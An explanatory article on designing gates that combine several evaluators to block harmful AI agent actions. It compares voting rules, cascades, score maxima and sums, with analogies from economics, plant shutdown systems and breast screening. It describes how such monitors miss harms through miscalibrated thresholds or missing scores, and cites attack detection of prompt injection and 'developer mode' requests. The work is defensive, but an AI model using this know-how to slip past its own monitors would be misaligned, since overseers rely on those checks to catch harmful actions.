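| Unanimous-block (five of five) | almost 0% | 67% | almost 0 | 67 |

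The two-of-five rule produces fewer false blocks and fewer false allowances than a single evaluator. A harmless case receives 0.1 objections on average and a harmful one receives 4, so a requirement of two is well between them. For the gate to block a harmless case, at least two evaluators must wrongly object to it. There are ten possible pairs, and each pair errs together 0.04% of the time, so the gate blocks about 0.4% of harmless cases. For a harmful case to get through, at least four of the five evaluators must miss it. The rule can reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do, because it uses evidence from five verdicts instead of one. The operator must run five evaluations per case to get that evidence.

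Combining evaluators by vote can lower both error rates at once, but it takes at least three evaluators. Suppose each evaluator independently blocks 2% of harmless cases and allows 20% of harmful ones. With two evaluators, blocking when either votes to block gives 4% false blocks and 4% false allowances, while blocking only when both do gives 0.04% and 36%, so each rule makes one error more common than it is with a single evaluator. Blocking when at least two of three evaluators vote to block gives 0.12% and 10.4%. This majority rule lowers both errors whenever each evaluator's own rates are below one half. The gate can get the same error rates by running two evaluators and calling the third only if they disagree. They disagree on about 4% of harmless cases, so the average harmless case needs only 2.04 evaluations.

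### How many objections to require

The rule that compares the probability of harm with how bad each mistake would be also determines the best k. An objection from one of these evaluators is 40 times as likely for a harmful case as for a harmless one (80% against 2%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 40. A clearance multiplies those odds by about 0.2 (20% against 98%).

If one evaluator objects and four clear the case, the odds of harm change by a factor of 40 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.07. The any-block rule stops the case even though it is less likely to be harmful than before anyone examined it. When 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, blocking on a single objection out of five is worthwhile only if a false allowance is more than about 144,000 times as bad as a false block. Two objections raise the probability of harm to about 0.14%, and blocking is then worthwhile if a false allowance is more than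 735 times as bad. Three objections raise it to 21%, and the threshold falls to about 4 times as bad. An operator who considers a false allowance 1,000 times as bad would therefore do best to block on two objections out of five, and one who considers it 100 times as bad would do best to block on three.

This arithmetic assumes that all five evaluators judge the same question. Many gates instead use specialists, such as one check for leaked passwords and another for mass deletions, and a clearance from the password check is no evidence about a deletion. Suppose there are five kinds of harm and each evaluator detects a different one, missing 20% of those cases. Each also objects by accident to 2% of all other cases, harmless or harmful. The any-block rule then misses about 18% of harmful cases. A rule that requires two objections misses about 94%, because the relevant specialist usually objects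 alone. An operator who uses specialists therefore has to accept the false blocks that accumulate under the any-block rule or lower each specialist's false-block rate. If each falsely blocked 0.2% of harmless cases, the five together would block about 1%.

### Cascades

Running every evaluator on every case takes a lot of computation, so designers often start with an evaluator that needs little and run a better one only on the cases the first flags. In such a cascade, the gate blocks a case only if both evaluators flag it. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is a two-stage cascade.

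Suppose a cheap first evaluator flags 10% of harmless cases and misses 5% of harmful ones. A better second evaluator reviews only the flagged cases, objecting to 5% of the harmless ones and missing 10% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade's false-block rate is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. A harmful case is allowed if either evaluator misses it, so the false-allowance rate is 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%, which is worse than either evaluator's rate alone. Among 1,000,000 cases with 100 harmful ones, the first evaluator flags 99,990 harmless cases and 95 harmful ones. The second then blocks about 5,000 of the harmless cases and 85 or 86 of the harmful ones. A unanimous-block rule with the same two evaluators has the same error rates, but the cascade requires the better evaluator to examine only about a tenth of the cases.

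The second stage receives only the cases that the first stage flags, so even a perfect second stage would leave this gate with 5% false allowances. It therefore makes sense to set the first stage's threshold low, even though it will flag too many cases. If the first stage flagged 20% of harmless cases but missed only 2% of harmful ones, the cascade would miss 11.8% of harmful cases. False blocks would rise to 1%, and the second stage would have twice as much work.

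The second stage also receives a different mix of cases from the first. In the original example, about 1 in 1,000 flagged cases is harmful, against 1 in 10,000 overall, so a second evaluator calibrated to the overall rate will underestimate the probability of harm. It will probably also misjudge a larger share of harmless cases than it would in ordinary traffic, because the ones it receives were suspicious enough for the first evaluator to flag. If its false-block rate on flagged cases were 20% instead of 5%, the whole gate's false-block rate would be 2%. An operator should measure the second stage on cases that the first has flagged.

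A designer can also reverse the cascade and send the second, better evaluator only what the first allowed. An objection at either stage then blocks the case. With the original numbers, the gate would falsely block 14.5% of harmless cases and miss 0.5% of harmful ones, and the second evaluator would examine about 90% of the traffic.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the same two arrangements in organisations that decide which projects to fund. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one approve it, while in a polyarchy either of two firms can approve it alone. If approving a project is treated as allowing a case, a hierarchy follows the any-block rule and a polyarchy follows the unanimous-block rule. With equally good judges, a polyarchy accepts more of the good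 projects than a hierarchy does, but also more of the bad ones.

Which does better depends only on projects with mixed reviews, because both forms accept a project that both judges like and reject one that both dislike. Let p₁ be the probability that a judge approves a good project and p₂ the probability that the same judge approves a bad one. Let a be the share of good projects, z₁ the gain from a good project and z₂ the loss from a bad one. Good projects get mixed reviews with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) and bad ones with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The polyarchy earns more when accepting the mixed cases is profitable on average, which is when

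a × z₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × z₂ × p₂(1 − p₂).

If good and bad projects are equally common and the gain equals the loss, this reduces to 1 − p₁ > p₂. A polyarchy is then better if a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, since it gives rejected projects a second chance. Otherwise, a hierarchy is better.

That simple version favours the hierarchy for two evaluators with 2% false blocks and 20% false allowances, but harmful cases are rarely half of the traffic. When 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, the evaluators disagree on about 39,200 harmless cases and 32 harmful ones per million. A hierarchy would block them all, which is worthwhile only if a false allowance is more than about 1,225 times as bad as a false block.

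These comparisons hold each judge's standards fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let the judges choose their own standards, under some simplifying assumptions, judges in the polyarchy set stricter ones, because nobody would recheck their approvals and another firm had already rejected some of the projects they saw. With stricter standards, a polyarchy might no longer accept more good projects than a hierarchy. In one of their examples, this change reversed an earlier result, and the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad.

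Adding a second evaluator can reduce misses without raising false blocks if the thresholds are adjusted to suit the rule. Suppose two independent evaluators are each as noisy as A in the deletion example. Either one alone misses 50% of harmful deletions when it falsely blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. If the operator uses both and keeps the gate's false-block rate at 2.3%, the any-block rule needs a threshold of about 7.6 for each evaluator and misses 37%. The unanimous-block rule can use a threshold of about 5.1 for each and misses 31%. Averaging the two scores instead of counting verdicts would cut this to about 20%. An operator who changed the rule but not the thresholds would see one error rate fall and the other rise, and could easily conclude that the second evaluator had added nothing.

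*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size with the same binomial formula. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee should require more approvals when bad projects are more common or more costly. For a gate, this means blocking on fewer objections when harm is more common or more serious. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but less than one more per added member, and about half of one more if a judge's two error rates are equal.

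Their analysis also includes the cost of evaluations. Without that cost, an organisation could reach perfect decisions by adding judges, provided that their errors were independent. Judges who work in sequence can stop once the outcome is settled, but how much this saves depends on the rule. With the five evaluators above, a sequential any-block gate needs an average of 4.8 evaluations for a harmless case, because all five must clear the case before it is allowed. The two-of-five rule needs about 4.1, and the unanimous-block rule needs only 1.02, because a single clearance allows the case. Most traffic is harmless, so the rules that catch the most harm also require the most evaluations. Sequential checks also add delay, and Sah and Stiglitz noted that a hierarchy delays accepted projects the most.

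### Weighting each verdict

Counting objections treats every evaluator as equally trustworthy. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for combining yes-or-no verdicts from detectors of different quality, such as the sensors in a surveillance system. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* summarises the rule as a weighted sum of the verdicts, with weights that depend on each sensor's error rates.

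For a gate, the calculation starts with the logarithm of the odds that a case is harmful before any check. Each evaluator i that objects adds log((1 − mᵢ)/fᵢ), and each one that clears the case adds log(mᵢ/(1 − fᵢ)), which is negative for any useful evaluator. The gate blocks the case if the total exceeds log(C_block/C_allow), which accounts for how bad a false block is relative to a false allowance. Without the logarithms, each verdict multiplies the odds, as in the calculation for five equal evaluators.

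Suppose a gate has three evaluators of different quality.

| Evaluator | False-block rate | False-allowance rate | An objection multiplies the odds by | A clearance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fixed rule | 0.1% | 60% | 400 | 0.60 |
| Language model | 2% | 20% | 40 | 0.20 |
| Keyword filter | 10% | 30% | 7 | 0.33 |

If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful and a false allowance is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the gate should block when the combined verdicts multiply the odds of harm by more than about 10. An objection from the fixed rule is enough even if the other two evaluators clear the case (400 × 0.20 × 0.33, or about 27). An objection from the language model alone is not enough (about 8), and one from the keyword filter alone leaves the odds slightly lower than before (about 0.9). If the language model and the keyword filter both object and the fixed rule does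 not, the factor is 168. The best policy is therefore to block if the fixed rule objects or if both of the others do, which a gate that only counts objections cannot do.

This policy falsely blocks 0.30% of harmless cases and misses 26.4% of harmful ones. A two-of-three rule gives 0.21% and 28.8%, and does only about 5% more total harm, given the harm assumed for each error. The any-block rule does about four times as much. Weighting the evaluators matters less here than avoiding a poor choice of how many votes are needed to block. Weighting can also show that an evaluator is redundant. If a false allowance were 2,000 times as bad as a false block, a block vote from the language model alone would be enough, and the keyword filter could no longer change any decision.

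When all the evaluators are equally reliable, only the number of objections matters, so the best rule is a k-of-n rule, which blocks when at least k of the n evaluators object. Otherwise, the operator needs each evaluator's error rates, which *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes are "not readily available in practice". The paper proposes estimating them during use by treating the combined decision as correct. This avoids collecting labelled examples, but if only one evaluator detects a new kind of harm, it will look unreliable and its vote will count for less.

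The formula also assumes independent errors. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to evaluators with correlated errors, but the operator must then estimate how strongly errors are correlated within every pair, trio and larger group. Three evaluators have four such groups and ten have 1,013, so most operators would have to simplify.

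### Voting in shutdown systems

Chemical plants and refineries have long used k-of-n rules in systems that shut down a process when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Engineers call a single-device system 1-out-of-1, or 1oo1. In a 1-out-of-2 system, either device can stop the process, and in a 2-out-of-2 system, both must agree to stop it. A 2-out-of-3 system follows the majority. A false allowance corresponds to a failure on demand, in which the system doesn't act when it should, and a false block corresponds to a spurious trip, in which it stops a process that is running safely.

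Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), from an engineering consultancy, uses a single device with a 3.3% probability of failure on demand as its baseline. The binomial formula gives rough failure probabilities for the other arrangements. (The exact figures depend on how often engineers test the devices, because a stuck switch stays stuck until someone finds it.)

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Spurious trips |
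|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 3.3% | baseline |
| 1-out-of-2 | about 0.1% | twice the baseline |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 6.5% | far below the baseline |
| 2-out-of-3 | about 0.3% | about three times as many as 2-out-of-2, still below the baseline |

Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* explains that the factor of three arises because three devices form three pairs. The protection fails if both devices in any pair fail, so a 2-out-of-3 system fails on demand about three times as often as a 1-out-of-2 system. The process also stops if both devices in any pair cast false votes at the same time, so the system trips spuriously about three times as often as a 2-out-of-2 system. A 2-out-of-3 system is still much better than a single device on both measures, for the same reason that a two-of-five rule beats one evaluator.

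Considering only one type of error can make a cheaper system look better. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* describes a hypothetical manager who prefers 2-out-of-2 to 2-out-of-3 because it costs less and causes fewer spurious trips, without realising that it is twice as likely to fail as a single device. Safety engineers tend to make the opposite mistake. The industry standard IEC 61511 requires a specified spurious-trip rate for each safety function, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, observes that engineers are often preoccupied with failure on demand and unfamiliar with the concept.

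The combining rule in these systems can also keep one broken check from causing a false shutdown. In a typical shutdown circuit, a switch that breaks and cuts the current acts as a vote to shut down, so the device fails closed. A 1-out-of-2 system then trips whenever one switch breaks this way, but a 2-out-of-3 system keeps running on the other two. A software gate can do the same by counting a missing answer as one objection. If each of the five evaluators fails to answer 0.1% of the time, missing answers add about 0.45 percentage points to the false-block rate under the any-block rule, but only about 0.04 points under the two-of-five rule. This benefit disappears if all five fail to answer at the same time.

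### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening provides large real-world comparisons of rules for combining evaluators' decisions. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A needless recall is a false block, and failing to recall a woman who has cancer is a false allowance. Some programmes recall a woman if either reader recommends it. Others use arbitration, in which one or more additional readers settle disagreements. When a single third reader decides, arbitration is a two-of-three rule, with the third reader judging only the cases where the first two disagree.

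*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, only the second reader had spotted 627. Double reading with arbitration therefore recalled fewer women and found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, as the formula predicts for a two-of-three rule. The records are less informative about cancers that arbitrators wrongly dismissed, because those women were not tested further.

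In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed women for 39 months, which let them count many of those misses. They used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, including the original decisions of two human readers. They also tested replacing the second reader with an AI system from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, re-arbitrated the cases under each centre's own procedure. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every proposed recall.

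| Readers | Rule | Women without cancer recalled | Women with cancer not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Recall if either objects | 8.7% | 44.3% |
| Two people | Arbitration | 3.5% | 52.0% |
| One person and the AI | Recall if either objects | 11.8% | 34.6% |
| One person and the AI | Arbitration | 3.2% | 50.8% |

The miss rates are high because the cancers counted include those that caused symptoms before the next screening and those found at that screening, three years later. Some of these may not have been visible on the original mammogram. With two human readers, arbitration prevented about 2,330 needless recalls, but it also prevented the recall of about 56 women who had cancer or later developed it, a ratio of roughly 42 to 1. With the AI as second reader, the ratio was about 33 to 1. Whether arbitration is worthwhile therefore depends on whether missing one of these cancers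 is more than 30 or 40 times as bad as a needless recall. The answer may differ between a cancer already present and one that appears years later.

Arbitration also removed most of the extra detections the AI had added. Before arbitration, the human and AI pair flagged about a third of the women whose cancers emerged later, roughly twice as many as the two human readers. Afterwards, each pair caught fewer than 10%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of the 84 whose cancer location could be checked, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In those cases, the AI was right to flag the woman, but its marks gave the arbitrators little reason to agree. Replacing a human reader with the AI halved the number of initial human readings, but it increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other.

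The either-reader rule, under which a woman is recalled if either reader wants to recall her, also increases needless recalls. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screens, the first reader found 616 cancers with 2,312 needless recalls, or fewer than 4 per cancer. Under this rule, adding a second reader who could not see the first verdict led to 82 more cancers being found and 530 more needless recalls, or between 6 and 7 per additional cancer.

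A second reader adds much less if they make the same mistakes as the first or know what the first decided. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 Dutch screens on which the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, though the radiologists tried not to look before deciding. A single radiologist missed 36% of cancers. Two radiologists whose errors were independent would together have missed about 13%, but the actual pairs missed 31%, even when an objection from either was enough for a referral. That rule would have produced 1,473 referrals, and discussing disagreements removed only 25 of them. Most disagreements still ended in a referral because only one radiologist had to consider it necessary after the discussion.

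Arbitration can also fail when the second evaluator knows the first verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first decision copied some of the recalls. A copied recall looks like agreement, so centres that arbitrate only disagreements call the woman back without a third opinion, and more healthy women are recalled. A gate that shows one evaluator's verdict to the next has the same risk.

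## What happens when the highest concern decides?

Counting objections discards part of what evaluators report. If the threshold is 7, a concern score of 6.9 counts as a clearance, just like a score of 0. A gate can instead combine the scores themselves. The simplest way is the maximum rule, which blocks a case if the highest concern score among the evaluators reaches the threshold. The rule looks cautious because low scores from other evaluators cannot offset a single strong warning.

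When all evaluators share one threshold, however, the maximum rule is equivalent to the any-block rule. An evaluator objects when its score reaches the threshold, and the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one evaluator's score does. The two rules therefore block the same cases, whatever the scores mean and however similar the evaluators are. The maximum rule also shares the any-block rule's main weakness, which is that false blocks accumulate as evaluators are added.

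### Why the highest score rises with the number of evaluators

Suppose evaluators score harmless cases independently, and each evaluator's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two scores averages about 0.56, the highest of five about 1.16 and the highest of ten about 1.54, even though the cases are equally harmless. The highest of n scores is below x only if all n are, which happens with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score is below x.

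When the highest of n scores decides, the threshold must rise with n to hold the whole gate's false-block rate at α. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (Li and Fithian, 2020) gives the standard correction, which lets each of n independent evaluators falsely block only 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) of harmless cases. A limit of α/n per evaluator keeps the gate's rate at or below α even if the scores depend on each other in unknown ways. For five evaluators and a 2% target, the two limits are 0.403% and 0.4%, so the second is only slightly stricter.

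The evaluators in the earlier voting example each block 2% of harmless cases and catch 80% of harmful ones. On the bell-curve scale, their threshold is 2.05, and harmful cases score 2.90 higher on average than harmless ones. Suppose only one evaluator can detect a particular harm, and the others score those cases as they would harmless ones.

| Evaluators | Average highest score, harmless cases | False blocks if the threshold stays at 2.05 | Threshold that keeps false blocks at 2% | Share caught of a harm only one can see |
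|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 2.05 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4% | 2.32 | 72% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.6% | 2.65 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% | 2.88 | 52% |

As the last column shows, adding nine evaluators that look for other harms reduces the catch rate for this harm from 80% to 52%, unless the operator accepts more false blocks. The extra evaluators may still be worth adding if the harms they look for are real. But a check for a harm that hardly ever occurs makes the gate worse at catching other harms.

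### The maximum against the sum

The main alternative is to add the scores or, equivalently, average them. The sum of five independent harmless scores has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. A threshold of about 4.59 on the sum therefore gives a false block rate of 2%, as does a threshold of 2.65 under the maximum rule. Which rule catches more harm depends on how many of the five evaluators can detect it.

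| Evaluators that can see the harm | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 60% | 22% |
| 2 of 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 99% | nearly 100% |

If only one of the five evaluators detects the harm, the sum averages 2.90, well below the threshold of 4.59, because the other four add only noise. If all five detect it, the sum averages 14.5 and almost never falls below the threshold. The sum therefore suits evaluators that all check for the same harm, such as five language models that each judge whether a deletion is what the user wanted, while the maximum suits specialists that check for different harms, such as leaked passwords and mass deletions.

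The reason is how the evidence combines. Neyman and Pearson's method ranks cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed scores are if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. In this example, a score s from an evaluator that can see the harm has a ratio of exp(2.90s − 4.2). When all five evaluators can see it, their ratios multiply, so the exponents add and only the sum of the scores matters. When exactly one can see it and nobody knows which, the method averages the five ratios instead. A score of 3 then carries about 330 times as much weight as a score of 1, so the highest score largely determines the average.

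*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) examines the same choice for much larger collections of tests, comparing the largest measurement with the sum of the squared measurements. If only one of p measurements carries a signal, the maximum can detect it at a strength of about √(2 log p), while the sum of squares needs about p^(1/4). With a million measurements, those strengths are roughly 5 and 32. Once more than about √p measurements carry a signal, the sum of squares is essentially the best possible test.

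In a band of cases in between, neither is optimal if all the signals are equally strong. Li and Fithian considered signals of varying strength, which they thought more realistic. They proved that the maximum then does as well as any test across that band too, provided that very strong signals are at least as common as a bell curve implies. These results hold in the limit of a huge number of tests, so they are only a rough guide for a gate with five evaluators.

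At smaller scales, the evidence leans towards sums. In simulations with up to ten or so tests, *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) found that sum-type methods generally beat those built for rare signals, except when signals were both rare and weak, such as one among ten. In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) called the maximum "very difficult to justify in practice". They looked for the exact conditions under which it is the best rule and found an odd one, in which every other score must be less extreme than the one carrying the signal. This is a strong objection to treating the maximum as exactly optimal. It matters less when choosing between two simple rules, since the maximum catches nearly three times as much as the sum when one specialist in five detects the harm.

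Summing or averaging scores also tolerates noise better than taking the highest when every evaluator answers the same question. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh calculated how much of a single classifier's avoidable error remains when five independent, unbiased classifiers are combined. Averaging leaves 20%, the median about 29% and the maximum about 45%. An earlier comparison by Kittler and colleagues also favoured the sum, and they attributed this to its lower sensitivity to errors in individual outputs, according to *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020).

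An operator who doesn't know which situation applies can use both rules. Suppose the gate blocks a case if either the maximum or the sum reaches its own threshold, and each threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless cases reach it. Together the two rules falsely block at most 2% of harmless cases. The gate then catches nearly 100% of a harm that all five evaluators can detect and at least 51% of a harm that one can detect. The maximum alone would catch 60% of the latter. Li and Fithian found a similar hybrid practical in their simulations. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes another compromise, combining only the strongest few signals. A gate could do this by adding up the two or three highest scores.

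### When one evaluator's scores run high

All of this assumes that a score of 2.65 is equally unusual from every evaluator. In practice, one model may often give high scores while another rarely scores above the middle of the scale. Tumer and Ghosh warned that a single classifier that repeatedly gives high values can compromise the maximum.

Suppose one of the five evaluators scores every case two points too high. With the threshold at 2.65, the gate's false-block rate rises from 2% to 27%. If the gate uses the sum of the scores instead, the same fault raises the rate to 12%. An evaluator that scores too low causes a problem that is harder to notice, because the gate uses only the highest score. If the specialist for a harm scores one point too low, the gate catches only about 24% of that harm instead of 60%, with no surge of complaints to alert the operator.

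Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this effect in a program that reads messages between AI agents and flags attacks. A language model rates each message's risk from 0 to 1 for each of five kinds of attack. The threshold is 0.70 for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a message, and 0.50 for the other four. To adjust all five thresholds together, Gosmar and Dahl divided each risk by its threshold and took the largest ratio, which is a maximum rule with separate thresholds. A message with risks of 0.63 for prompt injection and 0.55 for data theft has ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, so the program flags it for data theft even though that risk is lower.

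At those default thresholds, one of the two models tested, Qwen3 8B, caught only 40% of attacks in the half of the messages set aside for testing. Gosmar and Dahl then used the other half to choose better thresholds, lowering them all by 40%. The catch rate rose to 69%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1% of benign messages. Much of the model's apparent failure to recognize attacks had come from its conservative scoring. The same procedure helped the second model, Gemma 4 12B, much less. Its catch rate rose from 85% to 90% and its false alarms from 10% to 14%. The messages were synthetic and half of them were attacks, so the rates may not carry over to real traffic.

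The basic remedy is to calibrate each evaluator on harmless traffic. The operator replaces each raw score with the share of harmless cases that score at least as high, so a value of 0.4% means the same thing from every evaluator. This takes few labels. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful case, too few to affect the result much. About 40 cases in the sample fall beyond the 0.4% mark, enough to set a threshold whose true false-block rate is typically within about a sixth of the target. The operator has to repeat the calibration whenever a vendor updates a model. This controls only false blocks, since measuring how much harm each evaluator misses still requires harmful examples.

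Once the scores are comparable, the thresholds can differ. In the example with five specialists, an operator who fears mass deletions most could let the deletion check falsely block 1.2% of harmless cases and the other four 0.2% each. The total false-block rate stays at about 2%. The deletion check then catches 74% of mass deletions instead of 60%, while each of the others catches about 51% of the harm it looks for.

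### When a score mixes likelihood with severity

"How concerning is this action, from 0 to 10?" combines two questions, how likely harm is and how severe it would be. One evaluator may answer 8 because a command will almost certainly delete a scratch file, and another may answer 3 because a command has a small chance of wiping a live database. The maximum rule acts on the 8, although the database is the greater worry. Calibrating on harmless traffic can't fix this, because it only shows how unusual a score is.

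The fix is to ask each evaluator for a probability, and only then weigh how bad each kind of error would be. Under the cost rule, a 0.5% chance of leaking a password should stop an action if a leak is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, but a 5% chance of losing a test folder should not if that loss is only ten times as bad.

When reliable probabilities are available for several harms, the exact rule is to add up the expected harms and block if the total exceeds the expected harm from a false block. Suppose five checks each find an expected harm equal to 30% of the expected harm from a false block. Together they reach 150%, so the gate should block, but the maximum rule would let the case through because none of the five justifies a block alone. This is consistent with the finding that the maximum suits specialists, because probabilities climb much more steeply than bell-curve scores and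 the largest usually makes up most of their sum.

Language models can confuse likelihood with severity even when their instructions separate the two. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers to estimate the probability that a proposed code change would fail its tests, and to accept or reject it. They used 720 changes, one that had passed and one that had failed for each of 360 issues. Some prompts weighted accepting a bad change and rejecting a good one equally. Others weighted accepting a bad change ten times as heavily and stated the matching rejection threshold, a failure probability of about 9.1%. The change and the evidence were the same under both weightings, so the probability should have stayed the same.

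The reported risk moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Most of that movement was ordinary inconsistency, because the reviewers also gave different answers when asked the same thing twice. The excess was about 4 to 7 points for three reviewers and 2 points for the fourth, DeepSeek, whose excess could have been chance. The direction was more troubling than the size, because three of the four reported lower risks on average when told that bad changes were costlier. One reviewer, from Mistral, gave exactly the stated threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a second model had cleared the change. It never gave that number in the matching cases where the prompt left it out. Kudum and colleagues could not tell whether it was copying the number, anchoring on it or working backwards from a decision.

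The shift made the reviewers' decisions worse than rejecting every change. Rejecting both changes for an issue loses 1 unit, the value of the good change. The reviewers' decisions under the 10:1 prompt lost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per issue. When ordinary code applied the same 9.1% threshold to the probabilities they reported when false allowances and false blocks were weighted equally, the loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13 units.

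Kudum and colleagues then built a gate that separates estimating risk from weighing costs. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, a second model supplies its own estimate, and code combines the two and applies the threshold. The code uses a weighted sum of log-odds, which suits two estimates of the same risk. At equal costs, this gate accepted 58% to 68% of the changes and did better than rejecting everything. At a cost ratio of 10:1, it accepted none. Separating the steps stopped the reviewers from making matters worse, but the evidence was still too weak to justify approvals at that ratio. Half of the changes in the test were bad by design, and the gate might approve more if fewer were bad.

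### Missing scores and vetoes

A gate that fills in a missing score with the highest possible concern blocks the action whenever any evaluator fails, because under the maximum rule that one score decides the case. Filling in zero silently removes the check. It is better to record the score as missing and decide on the rest. With four of the five evaluators left, the threshold can drop from 2.65 to about 2.57 while keeping false blocks within 2%. Deciding on the remaining scores is reasonable if the missing check has no bearing on the action, as when a mass-deletion check times out on a command that only reads a file. If the action is a deletion, the other four evaluators cannot replace that check, and the gate has to apply its failure mode or escalate the case.

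Another remedy is to let only a few evaluators block on their own, each for a named harm that it detects reliably. Gosmar and Dahl tried this with 1,000 messages, half of them attacks. Their program combined a language model, Gemma, with four simple text-matching rules and a check for suspicious behaviour over time. When any component could flag a message on its own, the program raised 84 false alarms, against 57 for Gemma alone, and caught no more attacks. They then let only two of the text rules block on their own, one for requests for sensitive files and one for attempts to switch on a "developer mode", and left every other message to Gemma. The 27 extra false alarms disappeared, and the program still caught 419 of the 500 attacks. The two rules also settled 89 messages without a call to Gemma, which took over nine seconds per message on a laptop.

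With the more cautious Qwen3, the same two vetoes caught 15 more attacks than the model alone and added 12 false alarms. That looks like a fair trade when half of the messages are attacks, but if 1 message in 100 were an attack, the same rates would mean about 80 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately wrote benign messages containing the phrases that the rules search for, so the ratio could be much lower on ordinary traffic. An operator should still measure a veto's false blocks on that traffic before relying on it.

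### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies to people who can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can launch an initiative that affects everyone. All the members want what is best overall, but each estimates the initiative's value with some error. If the true value is negative, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates it enough to go ahead. In one of their examples, Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, and they became the country's most reviled pests. Many others could have shipped rabbits there before him but had not.

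In their model, each person sees the true value plus an independent error from a standard bell curve and acts if the result is positive. If the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. This happens even if no one is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

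Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that letting any one member of a group block an initiative creates the reverse of the problem that arises when any one member can carry it out. Their example is the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under the maximum rule, the most pessimistic evaluator decides, so at least one of five evaluators has a 58% chance of blocking a worthwhile action with a true value of +1.

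They proposed three kinds of remedy. The first is to pool information before deciding, which for a gate resembles combining the scores. The second comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders lower their bids. Each member of the group should likewise estimate the value assuming that everyone else disagrees. If true values also follow a standard bell curve, the best policy is for each person to act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.

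The mirror image for a gate is for each evaluator to object only when its estimate falls below −1. With four evaluators, this lowers the share of +1 actions blocked from 50% to about 9%, but raises the share of −1 actions allowed from 0.06% to about 6%. This is equivalent to using a higher threshold with the maximum rule, but derived from a different starting point.

The third remedy is to defer to the group, through existing institutions or a majority vote, even while privately disagreeing. With five evaluators, a majority vote stops a +1 action only 3% of the time and allows a −1 action just as rarely. In software, the operator can build the vote into the gate.

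The model has limits when applied to gates. It gives a loss the same weight as a missed gain of the same size, but an operator may consider a false allowance 1,000 times as bad as a false block and want a bias towards blocking. It also assumes that everyone estimates the same quantity with equally good evidence. That is not true of five specialists, and a majority of them would outvote the only one that can detect the harm.

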